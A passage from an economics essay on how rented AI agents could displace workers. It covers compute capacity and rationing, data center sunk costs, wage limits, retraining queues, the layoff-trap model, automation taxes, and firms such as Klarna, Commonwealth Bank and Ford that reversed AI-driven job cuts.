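The last term is 4.2, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker works about 40 of them.

The number of agents per chip is by far the most uncertain part. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many a system can run at once without becoming too slow. On this test, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300, at 30 tokens a second each, and 1.4 for the older H200. The gap may be exaggerated because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. The test also used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run than the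 best models.

Li and Bye estimate that the hardware made possible by memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 57.5 agents per chip, that implies about 33 million chips. They also estimate that the same hardware, running top models nonstop, could supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers, which works out to one to five nonstop agents per chip.

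The table applies these figures to a one-gigawatt data center, with an assumed two kilowatts per chip. NVIDIA's results imply slightly less than one kilowatt, but they leave out cooling, networking and other processors. The share of computing that goes to agents ranges from 20% to 60%. The low figure is Li and Bye's conservative assumption for the share that earns revenue, and the high figure is a guess in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* for the share AI companies use to serve customers. Average use of 50% is an assumption that allows for quiet hours.

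| | Top model, low | Top model, middle | Top model, high | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share used for agents | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Agents per chip | 1 | 3 | 5 | 57.5 |
| Average use | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agents running at an average moment | 50,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 8.6 million |
| Equivalent full-time workers | 210,000 | 1.3 million | 3.2 million | 36 million |

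The highest estimate is about 170 times the lowest, mostly because of the choice of model. A separate calculation supports the range for top models. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate about 500 million tokens a second for requests with very long inputs. At 35 tokens a second per agent, that is enough for 14 million agents, or about four per chip. The estimate is based on Kimi K2.6, which is probably smaller than the best closed models, and this would make the figure too high for them. But it also assumes that the chips process each input from scratch, while real systems reuse most of the processing already done on an agent's history, and this would make the figure too low.

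If the shares and average use in the table held for all of Li and Bye's hardware, top models could supply as many hours of work as 14 million to 210 million full-time workers. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. So the limit would prevent a sudden worldwide switch to the best agents, but it would hardly affect a switch in one occupation. The hardware may also arrive late. At two kilowatts each, 33 million chips would need 66 gigawatts, although newer designs should do the same work with less power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needs of all the AI chips sold by January 2026 at just over 10 gigawatts.

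Hours are also a poor measure of work done. An agent that writes 5,000 tokens per invoice at 35 tokens a second spends less than two and a half minutes writing, while each of the ten clerks in the earlier example took almost ten minutes per invoice. One agent can do the work of many clerks on such a task, though even a million agents may be worth nothing on a task they usually get wrong.

### Signs of rationing

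AI companies already limit use at busy times. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut customers' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. Some employers also set limits. Apple reportedly caps some of its software engineers at $300 of tokens a day. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand for chips as greater than supply.

The best models can remain scarce even while the price of last year's performance falls sharply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of large models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. A firm that needs only a small model to process its invoices would then hardly notice the shortage.

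A firm that needs the best model has less flexibility than its contract appears to give it, especially if its busy periods coincide with everyone else's. Accounts departments tend to be busy at the end of the quarter, just as neighboring farms all needed a reaper at harvest time. If the provider cuts quotas then, the firm needs people who can take over. Workers therefore regain some of the busy-day work that they keep in Fornino and Manera's model.

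### The provider's sunk cost

A firm that rents agents doesn't have to buy machines, but someone still has to buy them. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Building it took a far larger single investment than buying any invoice machine.

AI companies mostly rent as well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A customer who pays by the invoice is therefore at the end of a chain of contracts, and the cloud companies and their lenders bear much of the risk that customers will stop buying. Customers who commit to a minimum spend take on some of that risk.

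AI chips are less specialized than a factory robot, since any data center can use them, but they can still lose value when better chips arrive. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 and cuts the cost of tokens by a factor of 35. NVIDIA measured these gains itself, and typical gains may be much smaller. Even a threefold gain would hurt owners of older chips, because the resale price depends on what the chips can earn, and competitors with new ones can charge less.

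### Why owners want to fill their data centers

Once the owner has paid for a data center, that cost is sunk, so the owner has a reason to sell cheaply. Salter's rule for old factories implies that the owner should keep running the chips as long as the price covers their running costs.

Suppose each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building, and lasts five years. At 10% interest, the owner needs to earn about $1.50 an hour per chip to recover that money. Electricity and staff add 30 cents. Building makes sense only if the investor expects to earn at least $1.80 an hour on average, or more if the chips will sometimes be idle. But once the chips are running, renting them out at any price above 30 cents is better than leaving them idle. If investors have built too many data centers, competition could push the price from $1.80 to as low as 30 cents, a fall of five-sixths.

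This reverses the usual effect of sunk costs on automation. They gave users a reason to wait when users had to buy the machine themselves, but once a provider has bought it, they give the provider a reason to find more work for agents, through discounts, free trials and help with set-up. Anthropic's encouragement of off-peak use shows that this incentive can exist even during a shortage, because chip capacity unused at night can't be saved for the morning.

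The price may stay above the running cost. A provider with few competitors may leave some chips idle rather than cut the price for all its customers. It can also use spare chips for training and experiments, so they have value even when customers don't want them. And cheaper computing lowers only a firm's usage fees, which made up about a quarter of the agents' cost per invoice in the earlier example.

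### Who pays for the next data center

An oversupply can't keep computing cheap forever, because investors won't build more capacity at prices below the full cost. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. Li and Bye calculate that the leading AI companies' revenue will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But the hardware in their main estimate implies revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only 20% of it serves paying customers. In October 2026, they were unsure whether demand would grow fast enough to prevent a glut of agents.

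If a financial squeeze bankrupted a data center's owner, the creditors would probably sell the data center to someone who would keep it running. A buyer who paid $10,000 per chip instead of $50,000, and used each chip for five years, would need only about 60 cents an hour per chip to cover all costs. Agents would become cheaper for customers, but few investors would be willing to build more capacity. A bust could therefore speed up adoption for a few years and then slow it once demand caught up with the installed chips.

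Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask whether automation could run short of money for a deeper reason. Automation needs continuing investment, and some of that comes from workers' savings. If machines and agents reduce workers' income too quickly, they also reduce the savings that pay for more machines and agents. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings:

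savings from the income of capital and AI labor ≥ investment needed to continue automating

Suppose automation needs $300 billion of investment a year. Owners of machines and agents earn $1 trillion and save 20% of it, or $200 billion. Workers earn $4 trillion and save 5%, which is also $200 billion. There is enough money, but only because workers contribute. If automation cut wages to $1.5 trillion before owners' income had grown, total savings would drop to $275 billion and automation would have to slow. Once owners earn $1.5 trillion, they save the whole $300 billion themselves.

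Breakaway can happen without economic growth. If total income fell from $5 trillion to $4.9 trillion but owners' income rose to $1.5 trillion, owners could still finance everything. Wages don't have to collapse either, because AI labor can raise workers' income if it is a poor enough substitute for them. Edhan and Hellman find that investors who can see workers' income shrinking should start relying less on workers' savings early, while those savings are still useful.

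The model holds each group's saving rate fixed, so it leaves out changes in saving that might fill a gap. It is more useful for thinking about an advanced stage of automation than about the next few years. Few firms so far report that AI has reduced their employment, so a shortage of workers' savings is unlikely to stop investment soon; disappointing sales are a more immediate risk.

### What scarce computing does to wages

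Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies what happens to wages in the long run if computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In a competitive economy, a worker's pay then approaches the cost of the computing that would do the same work:

wage = price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

For work that people keep to themselves, the wage is below this amount, since otherwise it would pay to automate the work.

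Agents could process the 12,500 invoices a clerk handles in a year for 52 cents each, or $6,500 in usage fees. If the agents needed no checking and made no more mistakes than the clerk, no firm would pay the clerk more than $6,500 a year to process invoices. But people can move to work that is harder for computers. If the clerk can also settle disputes with suppliers, and agents would need $40,000 of computing a year to do that equally well, the clerk should settle disputes instead and could earn up to $40,000 a year.

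Restrepo finds that wages stay above zero and, on average, end up higher than before. But they stop growing with the economy, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Suppose replacing all workers would take $10 trillion of computing a year, and the economy's computers supply $40 trillion. Labor's share then can't exceed 20%. If the computers' contribution grows tenfold, the maximum falls to about 2.4%.

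By Restrepo's own figures, that limit is far off. Restrepo estimates the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Li and Bye count far more agents because a model can do many tasks with much less computing than a brain is thought to use. These brain estimates are therefore a poor guide to when agents will become cheap enough to replace people.

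Until then, a shortage of computing power supports wages. If it doubled the price of tokens, the most a firm would pay the clerk to process invoices would rise from $6,500 to $13,000. Better software has the opposite effect. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even the slowest of those rates would cut the $6,500 to about $720 within a year.

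Scarcity also affects who loses work first. Suppose an hour on one chip can replace $30 of programming or $4 of clerical work. If renting the chip costs $6 an hour, firms will replace programmers but keep clerks. If the price falls to $2, they will replace both. The shortage protects workers whose pay is low relative to the cost of the computing needed to replace them, unless a small, cheap model can do their work.

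Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that the outcome for workers depends on whether there is more computing power than useful work for it. While computing is scarce, people are valuable because they save it. If there is a glut and AI can work without people, the rental price of computing falls to zero, and workers who know less than the AI lose their jobs. If there is a glut but every task still needs a person, all the income goes to labor. Garicano's example is radiology. AI has beaten specialists on some tests, but varied real-world cases and legal liability keep a person involved, and demand for radiologists is at a record high.

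Whether a glut lasts depends on how much it costs to turn a messy need into a task an agent can do, with the right data and a way to check the result. Let z be the average value an agent produces from such a task and C the cost of preparing it. If C is less than z, firms keep creating tasks until computing is scarce again, and its rental price settles at

z − C

If an agent produces an average of 80 cents of value per task and preparing the task costs 50 cents, 30 cents is left to pay for computing. If preparation costs 90 cents, firms create no new tasks, and the glut continues.

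Much of integration is preparing tasks, so cheaper integration affects workers in two opposing ways. It lets a firm hand its existing invoices to agents sooner, which displaces clerks. It also makes new uses of agents worthwhile, which keeps computing scarce and people's time valuable. The second effect helps the displaced clerks only if they can do work that would otherwise use a lot of computing.

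## What faster replacement does to workers and to demand

A displaced clerk needs time to find other work, so the speed of replacement can matter even if the same number of jobs are eventually lost. If 1,000 clerks in a city lose their jobs over 15 years, many would have retired or moved on anyway, and other employers have time to create openings. If all 1,000 lose their jobs in one spring, they compete for the same openings and training places.

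### A queue for new work

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this queue. Automation eventually takes over 35% of all work, and the model begins when a tenth of that has already happened. Adoption then follows an S-curve:

yearly change in a = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of the eventual automation that has happened so far, and κ (kappa) sets the speed. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% if κ is 0.3, and 4.4 years if κ is 1. In both cases, 31.5% of the workforce eventually loses its work.

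Faster replacement changes how many people lose their jobs at once. Displacement peaks when adoption is half complete, at 0.35 × κ ÷ 4 of the workforce a year. That is about 2.6% on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one. For comparison, the share of American firms using AI has been rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that pace, the share would take ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, though most of this use doesn't replace anyone.

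Displaced workers then have to prepare for other work, and there are only so many instructors, courses and advisers to help them. If U people are in the queue and Z is the most that the system can return to work in a year, the number it actually returns is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U ÷ Z))

The figure of 1.26 comes from American training records and means that people need nine or ten months on average when there is no crowding. Suppose a workforce of one million has a Z of 26,250. With 10,000 people in the queue, the system returns about 10,000 a year, so the average wait is a year. If the queue grows to 100,000, the system returns only 26,000 a year, and the average wait rises to almost four years.

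On the fast path, employers displace about 286,000 people from this workforce in the first 4.6 years. The system can return at most 121,000 of them to work in that time, so at least 165,000 are still waiting or have given up.

In the model, people leave the labor force for good, for example on disability benefits or through early retirement, when that is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when the queue is long or when many retrained workers push down wages in the jobs they move into. The share of displaced workers who leave for good rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one, or from about 25,000 people to 82,000 in the workforce of one million. Levy Yeyati set the 8% to match a survey of Americans who had lost their jobs, so only the increase is a result of the model.

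The size of that increase depends heavily on Z, which nobody has measured. Levy Yeyati sets Z by scenario, and in the main scenario it equals peak displacement on the slow path. If Z is half as large, the share who leave rises from 24% to 45%.

Real capacity could be much higher or lower than in the main scenario. The federal program that supplied the training records trained only about 37,000 displaced workers in a year, but most people find new work without it. American private employers eliminate more than ten million jobs in a normal year without causing a queue like this one. However, many of the people who lose those jobs can do the same work for another employer, which a clerk can't do if the whole occupation is shrinking. The 26% therefore illustrates what crowding can do and is not a forecast.

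### When a fast transition is worth it

A fast transition also brings the benefits of automation sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that automation would have to raise productivity by more than 12.0% by the end of the transition for the fast path to be better than the slow one, measured by market output. About 8.1 points of that make up for people who leave work for good, and 3.8 points make up for time in the queue.

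The loss is smaller when measured by welfare, at 7.2%, because people who leave work get some value from their free time. Levy Yeyati puts that value at 58% of what they would have earned, based on an experiment with job applicants. That leaves 42% of the loss from people leaving work, or 3.4 points, while the loss from time in the queue stays the same.

Doubling retraining capacity lowers the welfare figure to 3.4%, and halving capacity raises it to 9.0%. If capacity is scarcer still, the figure falls to 7.6%, because so many people leave even on the slow path that faster replacement adds less harm.

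Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with estimated productivity gains from AI of 1.4% to 9.4%. The highest estimate passes the welfare test but not the output test. These estimates may be too low for capable agents. If agents did 31.5% of all work at 30% of the cost of people, they would save 22% of the wage bill. That is about 13% of output if wages are 60% of output, so the fast path would narrowly pass both tests. If agents instead cost 80% as much as people, the gain would be less than 4% and the fast path would fail both.

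By this rough calculation, fast replacement does the most damage when AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. Passing the tests doesn't mean displaced workers gain, because Levy Yeyati counts a dollar the same whoever receives it.

### Workers who can't borrow

Even a worker who is sure to find another job may suffer badly while looking for one. Suppose a clerk's income falls from $60,000 to $30,000 for three years and then recovers to $55,000. The clerk would like to borrow against the later income, but few banks lend to people without steady work, so an extra $1,000 now is worth much more to the clerk than the same amount in ten years.

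Firms don't take this into account when they decide how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi show in *Inefficient Automation* (2024) that firms therefore automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality. In their model of the American economy, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years if the government does nothing. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing automation at about 5% at first, rising to 7% over a decade and falling to roughly zero by year 25.

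The benefits are modest. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4% in an earlier draft, so estimates of this kind can change a lot with the details of the model.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) reaches a similar policy from American evidence on routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year. At that rate, half would still be in the same kind of work after about 26 years. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and, in the model, do not recover until 2025. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a tax of 7.5% to 10% on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards, would have eliminated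 the workers' losses.

Yet they find no benefit from slower technical progress, even though, like a tax, it keeps machines more expensive. Suppose a worker costs $51,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $50,000. A 5% tax adds $2,500 to the cost of the machine, so the firm keeps the worker, and the economy gives up a saving of only $1,000. Another firm can replace a similar worker with a $30,000 machine. It still automates and pays $1,500 in tax, which the government can give to displaced workers. If slower progress had made machines 5% more expensive instead, the second firm would also pay $1,500 more, but that money would go on extra materials and labor to build the machine, so the government couldn't give it to displaced workers.

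The sunk costs of older automation mostly acted like slower progress. They delayed the replacement of workers, but they also used up real resources on installation and on machines that firms might later abandon. So even if workers benefited from the delay, keeping automation expensive would be a wasteful way to restore it. A temporary tax could cause the same delay and raise money.

### What became of the telephone operators

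AT&T's switch to dial telephones is a good test of sudden displacement, because it was gradual nationally but abrupt within each city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies cities of up to 100,000 people, where the company usually converted everyone's telephone at once. After a conversion, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

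Feigenbaum and Gross tracked the women who already had these jobs by linking their census records over ten years, using family trees to follow those who changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods, both in cities that switched and in cities that didn't.

The switch made operators about eight percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. The drop was larger for women over 25, at 12 to 14 points, about seven of which came from women who no longer worked at all. Operators who were still working had moved to occupations that paid about 5% less, on average, than the ones they would otherwise have had. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators had found work within a year, though many had been unemployed first and earned less afterwards.

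Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. Their employment didn't fall with the loss of operators' jobs, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, also find that women aged 19 to 22 got jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paid ones.

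Payroll data on AI so far show the reverse of what happened to AT&T's operators, with young workers in exposed occupations losing ground and experienced ones keeping their jobs. The two patterns may be compatible, because AT&T removed a whole job at once, so experience did not protect the operators. Firms that adopt AI in small steps can instead hire fewer beginners. The operators' history suggests that those beginners may find other work, but only if other employers are growing.

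That condition was easier to meet in the 1920s than it might be in a fast AI transition. Only about 2% of young working women were operators, and typing work was expanding. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and where the Depression had weakened demand, other jobs made up for less of the loss.

Cities also switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Displaced operators were more likely than others to move away, and for years they could move to cities that still had switchboards. A better AI model, by contrast, can reach every city, and many occupations, on the same day.

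### The layoff trap

Firms can also suffer from fast replacement, because the workers they replace are somebody's customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study a market with N identical firms. Automating a task saves a firm an amount s, but it also reduces spending on the firms' products by

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the wage, λ (lambda) is the share of workers' income they spend on these products, and η (eta) is the share of lost income displaced workers recover from new jobs or benefits. If the wage is 1, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3, then ℓ is 0.35. If an agent does the task for 0.30, s is 0.70.

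The firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/N of the lost demand, because its rivals lose sales too. With 100 firms, it loses 0.0035. The main thing holding it back is friction, k, which makes each further task harder to automate than the one before. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

while the share that would maximize the firms' combined profits is

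(s − ℓ) ÷ k

Neither share can be less than 0 or more than 1. With many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, and the results are:

| Friction (k) | Share that firms automate | Share that is best for all the firms together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reducing friction at first widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much automation is in their joint interest, because it lets them automate everything before that benefits them jointly. Reducing friction further closes the gap, because automating everything becomes cheap enough to be worthwhile even after counting all the lost sales.

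Closing the gap does not help workers, because "best" here refers only to profits. If firms automate every task in this example, workers as a group keep 30% of their original income. A government that also valued workers' income would choose less automation than the firms' joint optimum, unless it gave that income too little weight to matter against very large savings.

With no friction, firms can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all are worse off. This happens only if the saving from replacing a worker (s) is less than the spending lost as a result (ℓ). Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 and an agent does the same work for $48,000. Replacing the clerk saves the firm $12,000 but reduces spending in the market by $21,000. With 100 firms, the firm that replaces the clerk bears only $210 of that loss, so it goes ahead. If all of them do the same, each ends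 up $9,000 worse off per clerk. If the agent costs $18,000 instead, each firm saves $42,000 per clerk and comes out $21,000 ahead. As in Levy Yeyati's model, automation does the most harm when it saves little.

The model does not include time, so friction limits how much firms automate, not how soon. Friction also mostly represents the difficulty of integration, much of which remains when a firm rents. But speed could still matter through η, because displaced workers recover less of their income if fast replacement creates a long queue for new work. Lowering η from 0.3 to 0.1 raises ℓ to 0.45. With a friction of 1, firms still automate 70% of their tasks, while the joint optimum falls from 35% to 25%.

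Firms would struggle to keep an agreement to automate less, since each gains by breaking it and can hide how much it automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that automation is largely irreversible, so rivals can't undo a breach by punishing the firm responsible. This point is weaker for rented AI agents, which a firm can cancel, but firms would still be tempted to cheat.

### Who else might spend the money

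Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the basic model's extreme assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Without friction, total spending doesn't fall if owners spend at least ℓ ÷ s of their savings in the same market. In the example with the $18,000 agent, that share is half, because the firm saves $42,000 and the displaced clerk's lost spending is $21,000.

Owners' spending helps less when there is friction. A firm keeps automating until the last task saves it almost nothing after integration costs. Automating that task brings owners hardly any extra profit to spend, but the worker who used to do it still spends less. If there are many firms and k is 1, the gap therefore stays close to 0.35 even if owners spend most of their profits in the market.

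A more serious weakness is that the model covers only one market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this makes the problem look smaller than it is, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. It could equally make the problem look larger, because owners who put their profits into data centers pay builders and electricians, who are also customers. If total spending falls anyway, central banks can cut interest rates and governments can spend more. The model explains how firms can damage their own market more convincingly than it predicts a general slump.

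The assumption about reemployment matters just as much. If displaced workers recover all their income, ℓ is zero and the gap disappears. If they move to better-paid jobs, each firm automates too little because some of the workers' extra spending goes to its rivals. With η at 0.9, the gap in the first row of the table is only 0.05.

The evidence on telephone operators fits both a low and a high value of η. More than half of the drop in operator work among women over 25 came from women who had stopped working altogether, so as a group they probably recovered less than half of their lost pay. But the employment rate of young women as a whole did not fall. The Dutch study of automation found a much smaller average loss, but this doesn't show which value is right, because the average includes people who kept their jobs.

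Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, a combination that would be hard to explain if automation only cut costs. Few firms have reported job losses from AI so far, so the test can't be run yet.

### How large a tax

All three models of taxation support a tax on automation, but they disagree about its size. For Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the right tax on each automated task is the harm to other firms:

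ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

With many firms, this is close to 35% of the wage in the example, or $21,000 a year for each clerk a firm replaces, which is more than the $18,000 the agents cost. Lehr and Restrepo's tax of 7.5% to 10% would add only $1,350 to $1,800 to that cost.

The taxes differ in size mainly because they correct different harms. The small ones give workers time to move, while the large one makes up for demand that would otherwise disappear. The smaller taxes are easier to defend because the evidence for a large loss of demand is weak. A tax that is too low can still provide much of the benefit. In the layoff model, the loss grows with the square of the gap, so closing half of the gap eliminates three-quarters of the loss.

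Two better-known remedies, a profits tax and a universal basic income, could help displaced workers, but in this model they don't slow automation or change how many workers are displaced. If a firm earns more by replacing its clerks, it still earns more after the government takes 20% of its profits. A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether they work or not, raises sales by the same amount whatever a single firm does.

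### Taxing agents that a firm doesn't own

A government can tax robots when firms buy them, but a firm that rents AI agents buys no machine, so the government has to tax something else.

The vendor's bill is the easiest thing to tax, because there are few large vendors and they already record what each customer uses. But agents can be so cheap that the bill is a poor measure of how much work they replace. In the invoice example, a 10% tax on the agents' $65,000 of usage fees would raise $6,500 a year. Collecting $21,000 for each of the ten clerks would require a rate of more than 300%, and the rate would have to rise whenever vendors cut their prices.

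A tax on bills would also fall on the many firms that use AI only to help their workers, and it would miss firms that run freely available models on their own computers.

The alternative is to tax the replacement of workers directly. In their March 2026 proposal, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll records, mandatory reports and audits of what firms buy. A firm would owe tax on ten jobs if it employed ten fewer clerks, handled as many invoices as before and spent more on agents.

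Taxing firms when their payrolls shrink targets the harm more closely, but it is easier to get wrong because payrolls also shrink when firms lose customers or buy better ordinary software. A startup that used agents from its first day would have no clerks to replace, so it would owe nothing and have an advantage over older competitors. Firms could also move the work to a country without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore suggest coordination between countries, or border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions.

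Combining the two kinds of record might work best. A low tax on vendors' bills would raise money with little paperwork, and the authorities could check payrolls only at firms with large bills. Because firms rent agents, a tax on use would affect every agent at once, while a tax on buying machines doesn't affect those that firms already own. The government could also quickly correct a rate that turned out to be too high.

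### More capacity, or better timing

Retraining capacity matters because displaced workers delay one another. At the peak of the slow path, Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker causes a loss worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years. The remaining 1.29 years fall on others in the queue, who wait longer or give up. Doubling capacity cuts their loss to 0.31 years.

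Governments may not be able to double this capacity. Beraja and Zorzi note that programs to help people find work often have mixed results, and Levy Yeyati cites a trial in France in which some job seekers' gains came partly from others' losses. Courses also have to prepare people for work that agents won't soon take over, which is harder to predict when AI improves quickly. If capacity instead grew by 5% a year from its starting level, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path would fall only from 7.2% to 6.5%.

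Delaying some of the displacement shortens the queue without adding courses. Displacing one more worker at the peak costs 2.51 years of earnings in total, compared with 1.22 five years later, partly because the queue is shorter by then and partly because later losses count for less. If average earnings are $60,000 a year, delaying that worker's displacement by five years avoids a loss of about $77,000.

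A firm that saves $42,000 a year by replacing a worker would give up about $142,000 by waiting five years, discounted the same way, so replacing the worker at once is better overall, even during the peak. A firm that saves $15,000 a year would give up about $51,000, so it should wait, but it has no reason to wait if it doesn't bear the cost to workers. Notice periods and severance pay delay both replacements. A tax of $20,000 a year during the peak for each replaced worker would stop only the second firm, and a tax of $5,000 would stop neither.

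## Stopping the agents and getting human capacity back

Replacing workers too soon would do less harm if firms could easily reverse the decision. Renting AI agents seems to make this possible, because a firm that stops using them has no machine to write off.

Suppose a firm expects rented agents to cost $2.10 an invoice, including 58 cents for mistakes. If the mistakes turn out to cost $4 an invoice, the total is $5.52, more than the $5.10 that clerks cost. The firm can stop using the agents that day and lose only the $60,000 it spent on set-up.

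A firm can also test the agents before it dismisses anyone, for example by giving them one clerk's share of the invoices for a month while the clerk checks the results. If every firm did this, firms would reverse most bad decisions within weeks, and few clerks would lose their jobs to agents that couldn't do the work.

The argument works as long as the clerks are still there. Once they have left, the firm can still stop the agents in a minute, but may need months or years to build a team that can do the work.

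### Firms that changed their minds

The best-known reversal, at the Swedish payments company Klarna, was small. In 2024 Klarna announced that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted in May 2025 that the company had focused too much on cost and got "lower quality" as a result. But the pilot that followed had just two freelance agents, and Klarna still didn't replace employees who left. The plan was also partly to replace one group of people with another, since Siemiatkowski hoped that such freelancers would eventually take over from the few thousand agents Klarna outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

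Klarna's use of AI kept growing. Customer Experience Dive reports that by the third quarter of 2025, the company's assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna denies that customers became less satisfied. Computer Weekly reports that the company's workforce fell by almost half over three years, from about 5,500 to under 3,000, as AI took on the work of people who left.

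Commonwealth Bank of Australia retreated further and faster. In July 2025 it announced it no longer needed 45 customer service workers because a voice bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The workers' union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The bank withdrew the cuts on August 21, the Cootamundra Herald reports. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologized. The workers could keep their jobs, move to others at the bank, or take redundancy pay.

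This reversal was easy because only a few weeks had passed and the bank could offer people jobs they already knew. Notice periods may therefore give a firm time to discover a mistake while it is still cheap to correct.

Ford is the strongest case from 2026, and it shows how much harder it is to get human capacity back once experts have left. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the company spent three years recruiting 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff, review designs and reprogram AI tools that worked badly. According to Quartz (2026), Ford vice president Charles Poon said the company had mistakenly expected that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before anyone could use their knowledge. In 2026 Ford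 ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier, but it still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs that year.

The Autopian describes Ford building up its engineering expertise through a mixture of promotions, rehiring and recruitment from other carmakers and suppliers. Ford also kept its AI, including a camera system that checks parts in 33 plants. This was more complicated than the simple swap of people for AI and back again suggested by the headline of Stan (2026), *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*. Even as a large company with plenty of money, Ford took years to gather the expertise it needed.

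### How often firms rehire

Surveys suggest that reversals are common, but some of their results are hard to believe. SHL, which sells employment tests, questioned 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 19.1% of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back. Among the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, that would be about 30 million people, yet American employers blamed AI for only 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. Perhaps many respondents counted losing a task as being replaced. The headline of a Fortune article, Joshua Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026), adds to the confusion by referring to nearly 20% of "U.S. workers replaced by AI", a much smaller group than all American workers.

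IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) reports a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, in which 32% of American hiring managers who had cut a job because of AI had since hired someone for the same or a similar role. Robert Half makes money when firms hire, and a manager who cut ten jobs and refilled one would presumably count as having rehired. Stan's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026) cites the research firm Forrester as saying that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester also forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of these layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay, though hiring abroad would do little to help the people who lost those jobs.

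Reversals could also be more common than the public cases suggest. Companies don't always publicize them, so nobody knows how many there are (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*).

### Why a team is slow to rebuild

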